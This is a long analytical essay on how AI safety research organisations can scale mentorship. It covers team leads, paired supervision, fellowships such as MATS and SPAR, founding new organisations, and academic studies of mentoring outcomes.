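Organisations seem to start wanting this kind of help at around 20 people. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on interviews MATS held in the winter and spring of 2024 with 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. It reports that organisations with fewer than ten FTEs often had little need for dedicated managers, since money was tight and the founders usually had the skills. Organisations developed a strong need for people who could manage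 staff, projects and research as they approached 20 FTEs. Those with 10–30 FTEs ranked such people above researchers who could run experiments quickly.

MATS began the interviews to check the common claim that a lack of research leadership was holding the field back, and found it only partly accurate. It found that the claim applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and that even there people skills often mattered more than ideas about what to research. This is some evidence against the view that research taste is what the field is short of. Part of the explanation is that many small organisations had formed around a founder with more ideas than the staff could test, so they needed people to carry out an agenda. By late 2025, when Teichman did his interviews, employers put more weight on senior people who could supervise. Both reports are MATS's summaries of anonymous conversations, so it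 is hard to say how much had really changed.

Employers also had trouble finding research vision and a willingness to compromise in the same person. Several chose the people skills and left the vision to their existing leaders. Large organisations can make this split formal. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* describes a manager who looks after the team's execution, careers, performance and hiring, alongside a research lead with no management duties. The salary is $340,000–425,000, more than twice what MATS pays, for someone with at least two to five years' experience of managing highly technical teams. (Anthropic had no such post open and was only collecting names.)

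A layer of leads spreads the head of research's judgement to more juniors but doesn't save mentoring time overall. A head with six hours a week can train two juniors directly. If the head instead spends 90 minutes a week with each of four leads, who each train two juniors, that judgement reaches eight. The leads together then spend 24 hours a week mentoring, so the organisation gains from this only if they were already able to mentor.

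If the example team makes juniors into mentors after two years instead of four, T falls to 2 and growth under the formula rises from 15% to 40%. But the formula assumes that someone with two years' experience teaches as well as someone with four.

Leads who are still learning research taste will pass on their own mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new lead's ratings of research ideas correlate at 0.8 with the head's, and a junior's ratings correlate at 0.8 with the lead's. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the junior's ratings will correlate at only 0.64 with the head's, and one more layer would lower that to 0.51. Results from real projects would correct some of the errors, including the head's, but they arrive slowly, which is why juniors need a mentor.

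In the lie-detecting probe example, a lead with two years' experience might well have asked to see the prompts. But that lead may never have seen a project get stuck on building a dataset, and so might have let the junior spend two months on one without deciding what result would make them stop.

The head can guard against this by approving each junior's research question and stopping point, while the lead supervises the work in between. New leads can start with one junior and write down their verdict on a project before they hear the head's. Any disagreements show what the lead still has to learn, much as in Olah's exercise for juniors.

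New leads also do less research. In the MATS winter survey, 95% of mentors said that time spent on another fellow would have come out of their own projects. They also thought they had become 18% better at mentoring on average, so practice probably helps, though mentors are not the best judges of their own improvement. An organisation that promotes its most productive researcher to lead two juniors should expect to lose most of a day of that person's research each week.

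### Selecting in stages and supervising in pairs

Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*. He chooses fellows by watching them work.

Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem and send Neel Nanda a write-up. The best 32 or so join a five-week online phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, reading papers and trying small projects, then spend two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. In the 2025 round, about eight people with the best sprint projects were to go on to a 12-week research phase, where each pair writes a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) describes the same online phase for the next round. An earlier version, in winter 2023–24, took 30 people and kept ten.

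Nanda meets each pair of juniors for an hour and a half a week, so his four pairs take six hours. A mentor in the example team has the same six hours but trains two juniors instead of eight. Pairing accounts for a factor of two in this fourfold difference, since eight separate meetings of that length would take 12 hours. The other factor of two comes from giving each project an hour and a half instead of three hours. Nanda can probably do that because he picks people who need little help, although the six hours also leave out his messages between meetings and any time he spends reading drafts.

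There is good reason to select people by their work. MATS analysed its own admissions and found that the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Coding test scores helped predict who got in but had essentially no relation to mentors' later ratings, perhaps partly because most people who got in had scored well, so their scores varied little. Watching someone do research for two weeks should reveal more than an application can, though the analysis didn't compare Nanda's method with the others.

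Almost all of Nanda's recent fellows have published a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. By August 2025, he had mentored about 50 people, of whom two led research teams at the UK AI Security Institute and another led a team under him at Google DeepMind. So this kind of supervision can produce people who go on to lead others. But Nanda picks a group from a larger pool of applicants and then keeps only about a quarter of it, so 45 minutes a week may not be enough for an ordinary junior.

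Much of the burden falls on the roughly 24 people in each round who do the sprint and go no further. Nanda says the median participant rates the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and in one cohort five of those who missed out found other MATS mentors through it. He also helped eight to ten of them turn their sprints into papers, and the six hours don't include that time. In winter 2023–24, paid participants received $4,800 each. Paying 32 people at that rate would cost about $154,000, roughly a research manager's annual salary, or $19,000 for each of the eight who continue.

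An employer can use staged selection for internships and fellowships, but few people will leave a permanent job for a one-in-four chance of another. Nanda also tells applicants that some people find the competition very stressful and that the online phase suits those who can organise their own time.

Any team can try supervising juniors in pairs, which also gives each junior someone to argue with between meetings. But the mentor sees less of each person and may not notice if one member of a pair makes all the decisions. One MATS mentor switched from group meetings back to individual ones after a research manager passed on feedback from the fellows. A short individual meeting every few weeks would take little time and would probably be enough for the mentor to spot the problem.

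### Peers, written guidance and shared tools

Junior researchers learn a lot from each other. In the winter 2023–24 survey of MATS fellows, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest named the other participants. One fellow, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, got enough guidance from another fellow and a research manager.

A team can have juniors review each other's plans before a mentor sees them. If that saves a mentor half an hour per junior each week, m rises from 2 to 2.4 in the example team, and growth rises from 15% to 20%. The saving depends on what the reviewers can catch. A second junior can spot a bug or an unclear graph, but might not question a probe's 95% accuracy.

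Written guidance lets a mentor's correction reach people who weren't in the meeting. After the trouble with the probe, the mentor could write a page telling juniors to read some of the raw data and test an obvious alternative explanation before they believe a good score. If mentors spend ten hours writing such pages and then save ten minutes a week on each of 12 juniors, they get their time back in five weeks. But a guide can only cover mistakes somebody has already made, and it won't help a junior choose between two promising questions. Someone also has to keep it up to date.

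Fellows in the 2024 extension often had to work things out by trial and error. Some saw this as a normal part of research, while others wanted pair programming or written resources on topics such as storing experimental results, keeping a team's software environments consistent, and using reinforcement learning to train language models. None of these should take up a mentor's time. MATS also admitted that some fellows had begun extending a former fellow's research without knowing of that person. A searchable list of past projects and who worked on them would have prevented this and taken little effort.

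Group activities can also waste time. MATS fellows rated seminars lower in a cohort where attendance was compulsory than in later cohorts where it was optional, although the speakers had also changed. About half of the winter 2023–24 cohort wanted fewer of the weekly discussions on AI strategy, in which fellows were included unless they opted out. MATS decided to make the discussions opt-in for later cohorts. Peer supervision will probably last longer if it centres on work the juniors have to do anyway, such as next week's experiment.

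### Organisations built around engineering

In the 2020 discussion with Gleave, the participant who proposed a large engineering team for data on biological risks thought such organisations could absorb $10–100 million a year. The participant complained that people in the field tried to solve most problems with experienced researchers, who are very hard to find in large numbers. Before anyone mentioned engineering teams, Gleave had said he would be very interested in funding scalable projects if the fund's budget grew enough, but that this wasn't the fund's comparative advantage at the time.

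In an organisation like this, a few researchers decide what to build and a much larger group of engineers builds it. If each engineer needs half an hour of a researcher's time a week, a researcher with six hours a week can direct 12 engineers. Engineering managers can do the rest of the supervision, and the software industry has trained plenty of them.

Parts of AI safety already work this way. In interviews for MATS, Teichman found that the leading AI companies treat safety research and building safety measures into products as separate jobs. They staff the product work largely with engineers from elsewhere in the company, who know its systems. The UK AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models, and MATS reported that Inspect's documentation gave fellows a decent starting point. A tool like this can save time for mentors in many organisations.

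The 2020 proposal might eventually need far fewer people. In 2024 one of the MATS interviewers guessed that each research agenda could use more than 100 extra people to run experiments if there were enough managers and money. Employers still wanted such people in late 2025, but the leading AI companies expected AI to replace most of these workers' skills within a few years. If that happens, a small group of senior engineers might get the same results.

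Leaders' mistakes are expensive in this design. If 20 engineers cost $200,000 each a year, a team that spends six months building the wrong thing wastes $2 million, and engineers who joined to build to a specification may not think it is their job to object. The organisation also trains few mentors, since most of its staff never choose a research question, so it will have to keep hiring researchers trained elsewhere. The design suits work whose requirements stay fairly stable, such as datasets and testing tools, but is poorly suited to exploratory research.

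### What suits each size of team

The table assumes two juniors per mentor and an hour and a half of research management per junior each week. Its thresholds are approximate and untested, though they fit what organisations told MATS in 2024.

| Team size | Where to start | What it takes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Written guidance, peer review and a part-time research manager | About six hours a week of management for four juniors | Founders do all the management themselves and stop doing research |
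| 10–30 | One full-time research manager, then a first team lead or two | About 18 hours a week of management for 12 juniors | The team promotes leads before they can mentor |
| Above 30 | Leads who can already mentor, with two or more research managers | At least 33 hours a week of management for 22 juniors, plus 90 minutes of the head's time per lead | The head loses touch with the research, and poor judgement spreads unnoticed |

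A team of six would use only a small part of a full-time research manager's time. It can give the work to someone who already runs its operations, provided that person likes coaching people and knows enough about the research to follow a conversation about it. Pairing juniors costs nothing at this size, but with only four juniors, one bad match affects half of them.

An organisation of ten to 30 people should usually add a research manager before team leads. A poor manager wastes a salary and some goodwill, but the team can correct the mistake within months, whereas a lead with poor research taste can misdirect two juniors for a year before anyone sees the results. Team leads should come first if the organisation already has people who could mentor but have no juniors, since assigning them juniors adds capacity immediately.

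Once the organisation has more than 30 people, the head can no longer follow every project. Spending 20 minutes a week with each of 22 juniors would take more than seven hours, and the head would still be unlikely to ask for the prompts at the right moment. The head might do better to pick two projects a month at random and go through each in detail with its lead and junior together. With 22 projects, each would be reviewed about once a year, and a lead with two juniors would take part in about two reviews a year.

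## Getting supervision from outside, or starting new organisations

Once an organisation's mentors have no hours left, and research managers and team leads have taken over what they can, further supervision has to come from outside. It can come from universities, fellowships, outside advisers or new organisations. Universities add hours that nobody was spending on AI safety before. The other options may only move an experienced person's time from one safety team to another, which helps the organisation that gains it but doesn't increase the total supervision available in the field.

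### Doctorates

In the Long-Term Future Fund discussion, Gleave suggested that juniors do a well-supervised doctorate in AI before moving to a safety organisation. Professors who don't work on AI safety then provide most of the supervision hours, so this route takes little time from the field's own mentors.

A mentor could prepare nearly four recruits with doctorates in the time it takes to train one beginner, based on the earlier rough estimates of 140 hours for a trained researcher and 550 for a beginner.

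Some of those recruits will never join, because they will develop other interests and get other job offers during four years of work on computer vision. Doctoral places are also limited. By 2020, Gleave had seen extremely talented people rejected from AI doctorates who he was sure would have been admitted a few years earlier. Another participant thought AI programmes were decent enough, but that graduate school in philosophy, parts of economics and biology could be demotivating and sometimes caused lasting psychological problems.

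The usual objection to a doctorate is the delay, which Gleave put at three to five years. This matters because many people in the field expect AI to transform the world soon. Hobbhahn (2023), in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, preferred to plan for 2033 or earlier. Someone who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish between 2030 and 2032 and, after 18 months in a safety team, could start mentoring between spring 2032 and spring 2034. But a beginner who joined a safety team in autumn 2027 wouldn't be ready to mentor until autumn 2031, only six months to two and a half years sooner. Short timelines are therefore a reason against training beginners as mentors by any route, not just through a doctorate.

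The bigger loss is the safety research that a doctoral student doesn't do in the meantime. If there is a 15% chance each year that AI makes further human safety research pointless, a junior in a safety team would do nearly three years of useful research, on average, over the next four. That is a lot to give up, but an organisation that has reached its limit has no room for the junior anyway.

Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programmes, gives a reason to move faster. It now estimates that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact, down from one to three years, mainly because people feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university to work on AI safety. The estimate covers perhaps the top tenth of participants in its research programme, and Kairos published it while announcing its own expansion. The estimate is also for how soon people do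 useful work, which can be long before they are fit to mentor anyone.

A doctoral student can also work on safety, though Linsefors pointed out that a student doing this in an ordinary department is more or less an independent researcher. The professor can teach experimental method but may not know which safety questions are worth asking. An organisation that would like to hire the student later could offer an hour of advice a month. This would take a mentor 12 hours a year, compared with about 138 for a junior on the team.

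### The size of the fellowships

Fellowships borrow a few hours a week from people who work elsewhere. MATS ran its first full-scale cohort in summer 2022 with 31 fellows and seven mentors. By summer 2025 MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and it planned for 120 and 100 in summer 2026. The number of mentors grew about fourteenfold in four years while the number of fellows roughly quadrupled. (Cohorts therefore grew by about 40% a year over this period. The doubling that Kidd described depends on the tiny first cohort and on MATS running more cohorts each year.)

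SPAR, which Kairos runs, is larger but part-time and remote. Kairos reports that it had 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. For spring 2026 SPAR advertised more than 130 projects, and Kairos later expected to accept well over 500 people in a single round.

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and pairs fellows with the company's researchers. Anthropic planned a pilot of 10–15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a five-month programme in Berkeley, lists 11 mentors for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), OpenAI started a fellowship in September 2026 in which its staff mentor the fellows, who have desks at Constellation.

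| Programme | Participants | Mentors | Participants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| MATS, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| MATS, summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 | 80 projects | 3.9 per project |
| Anthropic Fellows, since early 2025 | Over 200 in total | Not published with the total | Unknown |
| Astra, 2026 | Not published with the mentor list | 45 | Unknown |

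The fall from 4.4 fellows per mentor to 1.2 may overstate how much more attention MATS fellows now get. In the "megastream", MATS's largest group of projects, each project has a primary mentor, and some also have co-mentors who join meetings as needed. If the 100 mentors include many co-mentors, some fellows share several mentors, and primary mentors supervise more fellows than the average suggests.

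MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Two or three hours is common at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group, while one biosecurity mentor in the MATS autumn programme offered two half-hour meetings and said he would not debug code. SPAR asks mentors for 2–10 hours a week in total, which is between half an hour and two and a half hours per person on a four-person project.

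### Advice from other organisations' researchers

Researchers also advise outsiders without running a programme. Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had advised on over 70 pieces of outside work in two years.

As a rough guess, the team spent about 700 hours a year on this, assuming each piece took 90 minutes a week for three months. That is enough time to supervise five juniors of its own for three hours a week each. Some of this work probably overlaps with the fellowships, since Nanda is on the team.

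A small organisation can benefit from having an outside expert meet one of its juniors every fortnight to question the choice of project and the design of the main experiment, while a research manager follows the work in between. This suits a junior who can already run experiments much better than a beginner, because an adviser who hears about the project twice a month probably won't think to ask to see the prompts used in the experiments.

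### Whether fellowships add mentoring time

Fellowships do seem to get people to spend more hours mentoring. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor at MATS, about twice as many as it took. Most already had jobs and evidently thought they could spare the time. Mentors mostly take that time from their own projects, so fellowships seem to reduce the research done by people who are often among the best at it.

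A mentor's employer might still have wanted the hours that go to a fellowship. At 1.2 fellows per mentor and three hours a week per fellow, a mentor spends 3.6 hours a week, more than half the supervision time a mentor in the example team has. Any junior on the mentor's own team who is waiting for supervision could have used that time. But if the employer has frozen hiring, as some large ones have, those hours would otherwise have trained nobody.

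Companies that run their own fellowships keep much of the benefit. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work on safety at the company full-time, so its mentors are partly training and testing their own future colleagues. Mentors from a small nonprofit can be less sure of gaining a colleague, because a fellow trained at the nonprofit's expense may join a company that pays several times as much.

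The programmes also share some of the same people, so adding up their mentors would overstate the supply. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentors at Astra and also pitches projects to MATS fellows. Three of Astra's 11 empirical mentors take part through Anthropic's or OpenAI's fellowships. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors, 13 work for Coefficient Giving, the funder that Muehlhauser described as short of people to assess grants. Mentoring may well leave them less time for grant applications.

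Fellowships add most to the field's capacity when they turn new people into mentors. SPAR accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a former MATS fellow. It had 130 projects in its spring round, about 50% more than in the previous round, without changing that standard. A team could encourage a junior researcher who is a year away from mentoring colleagues to lead a small SPAR project. The junior would get practice, and if the mentoring went badly, it would affect three months of part-time work by volunteers rather than a colleague's first year. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support its newer mentors, which should reduce the risk for participants.

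Encouragingly, Astra's mentors now include three of its former fellows. Aryan Bhatt, who was a fellow under Shlegeris, now runs a team at Redwood Research, and Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean co-founded the AI Futures Project after their fellowships. Constellation picked these people to advertise its programme, so a count of how many former fellows now mentor would be much better evidence.

Fellows may not get much practice in choosing research questions, though. At Anthropic and in the MATS megastream, researchers pitch projects and fellows mostly choose among them. One MATS mentor, commenting on Kidd's post about founders, attributed this partly to incentives, since a fellow's career benefits most from a project with visible results, even if the mentor would prefer three months of careful thought. For his latest cohort, he picked people who seemed happy to sit and think. Employers will probably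 still need to teach former fellows a good deal of research taste.

### Hobbhahn's case for new organisations

Marius Hobbhahn wrote his 2023 post shortly after founding Apollo Research, and said it was "certainly biased". He thought people should normally join an existing organisation, learn from its mentors and help it grow, but that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the capable people available and were turning away far more of them than they hired.

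He guessed that there were twice as many capable people as places for them, counting only those who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting, and 20 times as many, counting those who could do so within half a year "if provided with decent mentorship". Organisations were short of that mentorship, so his argument is strongest for the smaller group.

Hobbhahn also thought the field should grow tenfold every two years or so, which is over 200% a year. He thought a handful of existing organisations could grow tenfold in four years, or 78% a year, but not in two. The field has grown 25% a year, and at that rate tenfold growth takes about ten years.

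In reply to people who said that mentorship was the bottleneck, he argued that many fairly junior people would make good mentors early on, because they had managed people in other industries or had good research intuitions from the start. He also said that many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had interesting projects and high salaries but taught few newcomers. New organisations would give both groups somewhere to mentor.

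Hobbhahn's first reply is, in effect, that the training time in the growth formula can be much shorter than four years. He said he knew lots of people with no experience leading research who could run an agenda for three to ten people, though they would make many mistakes at first. He thought trying and failing was better than never trying, since most of the people involved would otherwise contribute nothing. That may be right for the people themselves, but if several juniors spend two years on projects chosen by someone with poor research taste, they learn that taste too, and some will go on to teach others.

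Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun running fellowships in which their staff mentor outsiders, so some of their researchers' time is available for mentoring without anyone changing jobs. This somewhat weakens his second reply, at least for juniors who need only a few months of help.

Hobbhahn didn't think founders needed a great research agenda. A new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work, or take on projects that established organisations wanted done. He suggested that two to five people try working together for six months, with the option to disband. He thought little would be lost if more than half of such groups failed, since their members could apply elsewhere with more experience.

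After talking to people in several larger organisations, one commenter on the post concluded that bigger groups were harder to coordinate and slower to change direction, and that one project's mistakes could damage the reputation of the rest. The commenter had previously assumed that larger organisations were more efficient because they already had managers and operations staff. Another commenter preferred new teams inside existing organisations, partly to stop dangerous information leaking. Such a team could also borrow a mentor from another team in the same organisation, which a separate organisation can't easily do.

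### Who should found them

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued two years later that the field discourages the people who could start organisations. Researchers tend to get more status, higher pay and better access to advisers than founders do. He also thought that people whose sceptical, cautious temperament leads them to worry about AI are rarely the kind who raise money and launch companies. He wanted career advisers to present founding as a first-class option and funders to invite proposals for new organisations. He also wanted more support from incubators, which give founders advice, contacts and sometimes money.

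Some of this has since happened. In autumn 2026 MATS ran its first track for founders and people who build up the field, and Kairos plans to open an incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, supported having more founders but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. If the aim was just to make the field bigger, he replied, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which "can consume tons of talent". (He thought the results of doing this would often be quite bad, so he wasn't recommending it.)

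Anthropic's fellowship supports him on the numbers. If 150 of its fellows had finished by autumn 2026, over 50 would have joined the company, more than McAleese's estimate of its entire technical safety staff in 2025. But large organisations mostly want people who need little supervision, so their demand for staff is much less help to a junior who needs three hours of supervision a week.

Habryka also replied that founders of safety nonprofits need their own understanding of the problem and their own ways of noticing that they are wrong, because a nonprofit can carry on as long as donors like it, while a company that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers. He expected that encouraging young people to found something "in AI safety" would mostly produce businesses selling training environments only vaguely related to safety to AI companies. Kidd knew of two such start-ups,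 compared with about 150 organisations that he thought promoted safety. Habryka answered that these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such businesses would appear within a year or two.

Nanda agreed that founding was very hard, and generally recommended it only to people with some experience in the field. Founders constantly face difficult decisions with no mentor to defer to, and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He struggled to think of an organisation that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When someone asked about Apollo, another commenter named its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, but a third pointed out that his experience wasn't in AI safety. Apollo may therefore be a prominent exception.

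Kidd offered Nanda himself as a counterexample. When MATS first asked Nanda to mentor, he had published relatively few papers and had little mentoring experience, but he has since become one of the field's most productive mentors. He is a good example of someone learning to mentor by doing it, but this is a single success chosen in hindsight, and Kidd didn't say how many similarly inexperienced mentors had failed.

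The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Kidd accepted that strong researchers should found research organisations, and his case for learning on the job was mainly about training programmes, advocacy and products. Kidd, Nanda and Habryka all seem to want someone with good judgement to run a new research organisation, and such people usually have jobs already.

### What happens when a senior researcher leaves to found

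Suppose a mentor in the example team leaves to start an organisation. In the first year, fundraising and hiring reduce the founder's mentoring time from six hours a week to two. From the second year on, it is six hours again. The table shows how many juniors the people involved can supervise at three hours a week each.

| Founder's situation | Before | First year | From the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
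| Has two juniors, and nobody can replace the founder | 2 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Has no juniors, because the employer has frozen hiring | 0 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Has two juniors, and a colleague with none takes over | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |

In the first case the field loses capacity for a year and gains nothing afterwards, because the old team has lost as much as the new organisation has added. It looks like growth only because the new organisation has a name, a budget and some recruits. In the second case the field does gain capacity, and this is the case Hobbhahn had in mind when he wrote about mentors at large companies.

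The third case also adds capacity, but the old team could have gained the same amount by giving the colleague two juniors while the founder stayed. The founder needed to leave only if something other than a shortage of mentors was limiting the team's growth, such as a headcount rule or a director who didn't want a larger team.

Splitting a team doesn't by itself change its growth rate, because the growth formula depends on ratios. Two teams of three mentors grow at the same combined rate as one team of six, if nothing else changes. In practice, each team needs its own director and operations staff, and a team of three mentors loses a third of its mentoring capacity when one resigns.

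New organisations could still speed up growth by keeping people in the field. A researcher who is ready to lead but sees no open leadership post may move to a company that builds products. If new organisations raised p, the share of juniors who become mentors and stay, from 0.5 to 0.7, the example team's growth rate would rise from 15% to 25%, counting former juniors who mentor elsewhere in the field.

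Co-founders from other fields also help, but slowly. Two experienced scientists who each need two hours of the founder's time a week would together need four, twice what the founder has in the first year. A founder who plans to recruit them should first hire someone to run operations, or take on one scientist at a time. Before starting Apollo, Hobbhahn worried about finding operations staff, but he found that plenty of good people wanted the work.

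These cases suggest that a director whose team has reached its limit should work out who would supervise a senior colleague's juniors before encouraging that colleague to leave and start a new organisation. If nobody could do it right away, it may be better to delay the new organisation until a junior is ready to take over, or to agree that the founder will keep meeting the juniors for a while.

### Working without a mentor

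Independent research uses almost no mentoring time, which helps when mentors are scarce but leaves the researcher with little guidance. In the 2020 discussion, Gleave said that it was hard to do great work alone, and that he wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant before funding independent work for long. Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic about funding it, partly because she agreed with a participant that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether someone could have done well.

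Gleave accepted much of that. He was happy to pay people who might become good enough to hire within a few years, because employers avoid risky candidates and trial periods take a lot of supervisors' time. A year of independent work gives the candidate something to show employers. Some of the fund's other managers worried more than he did about bad incentives in established institutions, especially universities, and were more willing to support people outside them.

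Little is known about the results. The fund required progress reports but evaluated a grantee's past work in detail only when they applied for more money. Otherwise it reviewed grants informally, mostly those that had been controversial or had turned out especially well or badly. That was reasonable for small grants, but we can't use it to estimate what share of independent researchers produce good work or later find jobs.

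Hobbhahn called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people. He thought that hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and that most people work better in a team. One commenter on his post had led a machine-learning team in industry, then spent about 18 months doing alignment research alone on a small grant from the fund. Many organisations had rejected him, and he was tired of having no colleagues. He later added that the post had led to a good position. So employers had been overlooking someone employable, and his independent research had apparently done little to change their minds.

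Independent researchers are somewhat less isolated if they work in a shared office or a small group. Constellation says more than 300 people visit its research centre each week, so an independent researcher there can at least show someone a strange result at lunch. "Virtual" research institutes handle grants and employment paperwork for independent researchers, but the researchers still have to find someone to question their experiments.

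### How funders speed up and slow down growth

Funders have often held back new organisations because they were short of experienced people. In 2020 Habryka, then also a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, said the fund couldn't properly evaluate an organisation that had grown to a budget of $1 million a year. Three organisations at $500,000 each would have used up almost all its money. The fund therefore concentrated on individuals and very young projects, and hoped larger funders would take over later.

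Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder, had a similar problem. Replying to Hobbhahn in 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote that she was the only person there whose main job was funding technical safety research. She had chosen not to invite open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to study or change career, since new organisations with inexperienced founders often ran into complications.

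Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a standard "starter package", such as $250,000–500,000 for five people for six months. This would have reduced the work of assessing each group, and the six-month limit would have capped losses, but it wouldn't have given the five people a mentor. A funder could address that simply by asking each group to name an experienced researcher who had agreed to meet them every week or two.

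Coefficient Giving now seems much keener on growth, at least for training programmes. It gave Kairos $50 million for two years, and Kairos credits the funder, and Bergal in particular, with pushing it to be ambitious. Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 later that year, and aimed to reach 18 by the year's end. One commenter on the announcement warned that Kairos was taking on many new directions at once, and that an organisation growing this fast should be ready to let some people go afterwards.

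Most of the staff Kairos is hiring don't need research taste, so it can grow much faster than a research team, but its research programme still depends on researchers from other organisations to act as mentors. At about four participants per project, a round of 500 needs around 130 mentors, who would give 260 to 1,300 hours a week in total under SPAR's terms. Applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. The grant can pay for staff to read them, but Kairos still has to find the mentors.

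## Checking whether mentorship quality is holding

A team can keep the same number of juniors per mentor and still teach them less, for example because its newest mentors are inexperienced or its best ones have become too busy to read drafts. Managers can check for this in several ways, but each measures a different kind of quality and can show good results while supervision gets worse.

### Six measures and how they mislead

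The easiest way to check mentorship quality is to ask the juniors. MATS fellows in winter 2023–24 rated the mentorship they received at 8.1 out of 10. Juniors know whether meetings happen and whether the mentor has read their work, but they can't report a flaw that nobody pointed out to them. The junior with the lie-detecting probe would probably have given full marks to a mentor who praised the 95% accuracy without questioning it. Averages from a small team are also noisy. If individual scores typically vary by 1.5 points, the average of 12 juniors has a standard error of about 0.4, so a fall of half a point may be due to chance.

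Mentors can rate the juniors instead. They know the juniors' work better than anyone, but they usually chose these juniors and so have a reason to rate them highly. Their ratings also reflect the junior's ability more than the quality of the mentoring, since a brilliant recruit will impress even a neglectful mentor.

Time to independence, the T of the growth formula, is closer to what a growing team needs to know. But averaging it over only the people who have already become independent understates it, because the slow learners aren't counted yet, and the error is largest when a team did most of its hiring in the last two years. It is better to record what share of each year's intake can run a project alone after two years, then after three. Someone other than the mentor should judge this, because a team short of leads will be tempted to declare people ready too soon.

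Participants' later careers take years to observe, and people disagree about which jobs count as success. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* said he helped recruit for an AI safety institute from 2018 to 2020. His clearest effect on anyone was that a participant quit their job a few months later to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. A programme that counted all jobs at AI companies as successes would have included this one. Kidd estimated that about 80% of former MATS fellows worked on AI safety and about 2% on making AI more capable at the leading companies.

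Research output is easy to count, but counting it rewards quick projects, and a paper doesn't show whether the junior researcher or the mentor did the difficult thinking.

The last measure is whether juniors understand why their work matters, meaning they know which danger the project addresses and what discovery would make it pointless. A junior who knows this can adjust their work when the facts change. But people can rehearse a good answer, and an assessor may mistake disagreement for ignorance. Some useful work, such as building a reliable testing tool, also requires less of this understanding.

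### What large studies of academic mentors found

University records of who taught whom go back far enough to follow students through whole careers. Most large studies measure success by whether, or how often, former students train students of their own. This measure is unusually relevant to a growing team because it resembles p, the share of juniors who become mentors and stay.

Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They compared the number of students each one trained with the number expected from randomised family trees, which kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but reassigned students to mentors. Mathematicians whose own mentor trained fewer than three people trained 37% more students than expected. When the mentor trained ten or more, students from the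 first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

Busy, successful mentors may have given each student less attention as their careers went on. But Malmgren and his co-authors also suggest that students who hoped to train many people themselves may have sought out these mentors early, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The result for mentors with few students would also be inflated if the records are more likely to include an obscure mathematician when one of his students became prominent. The Scientist's *New scientists, better mentors?* also reported the more basic criticism that counting students may miss much of what makes a mentoring relationship successful.

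In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) studied group size directly by linking a crowd-sourced record of academic mentoring to publication data for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a student's group as everyone the same mentor trained within five years of that student's graduation. They classed groups in the top quarter for their year as big and those in the bottom quarter as small. A student counted as having "survived" if they trained at least one person in the 25 years after graduating.

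In the 1990s, students from big research groups were 30–40% less likely to stay in academia than students from small ones. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* gives a wider gap for physics in 1990, with 61% of students from small groups staying, compared with 33% from big ones. But the students from big groups who stayed had more citations and trained more students than the others who stayed.

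The gap remained when Xing and colleagues matched students on factors such as their mentor's publications and career stage. Students whose mentors published a lot also survived less often. In big groups, students who survived had written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no noticeable difference. This fits the idea that mentors in big groups have too little attention for each student, though mentors may also choose to write papers with the students who already look most promising.

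These figures come from the preprint. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 with the same main conclusions, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025). Its title now uses "thrive" for the big groups instead of the small ones, which fairly reflects how hard it is to say which group is better.

Kellogg Insight's *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020) describes the third large study, in which Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi tested whether students inherit something from an exceptional mentor. They traced 37,157 scientists and their 1.2 million papers from 1960 to 2017, and grouped mentors with similar fields, institutions, publications, citations and numbers of students. In each group, one mentor later won a major scientific prize. The researchers counted only students trained before the prize, when it couldn't yet have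 attracted better applicants.

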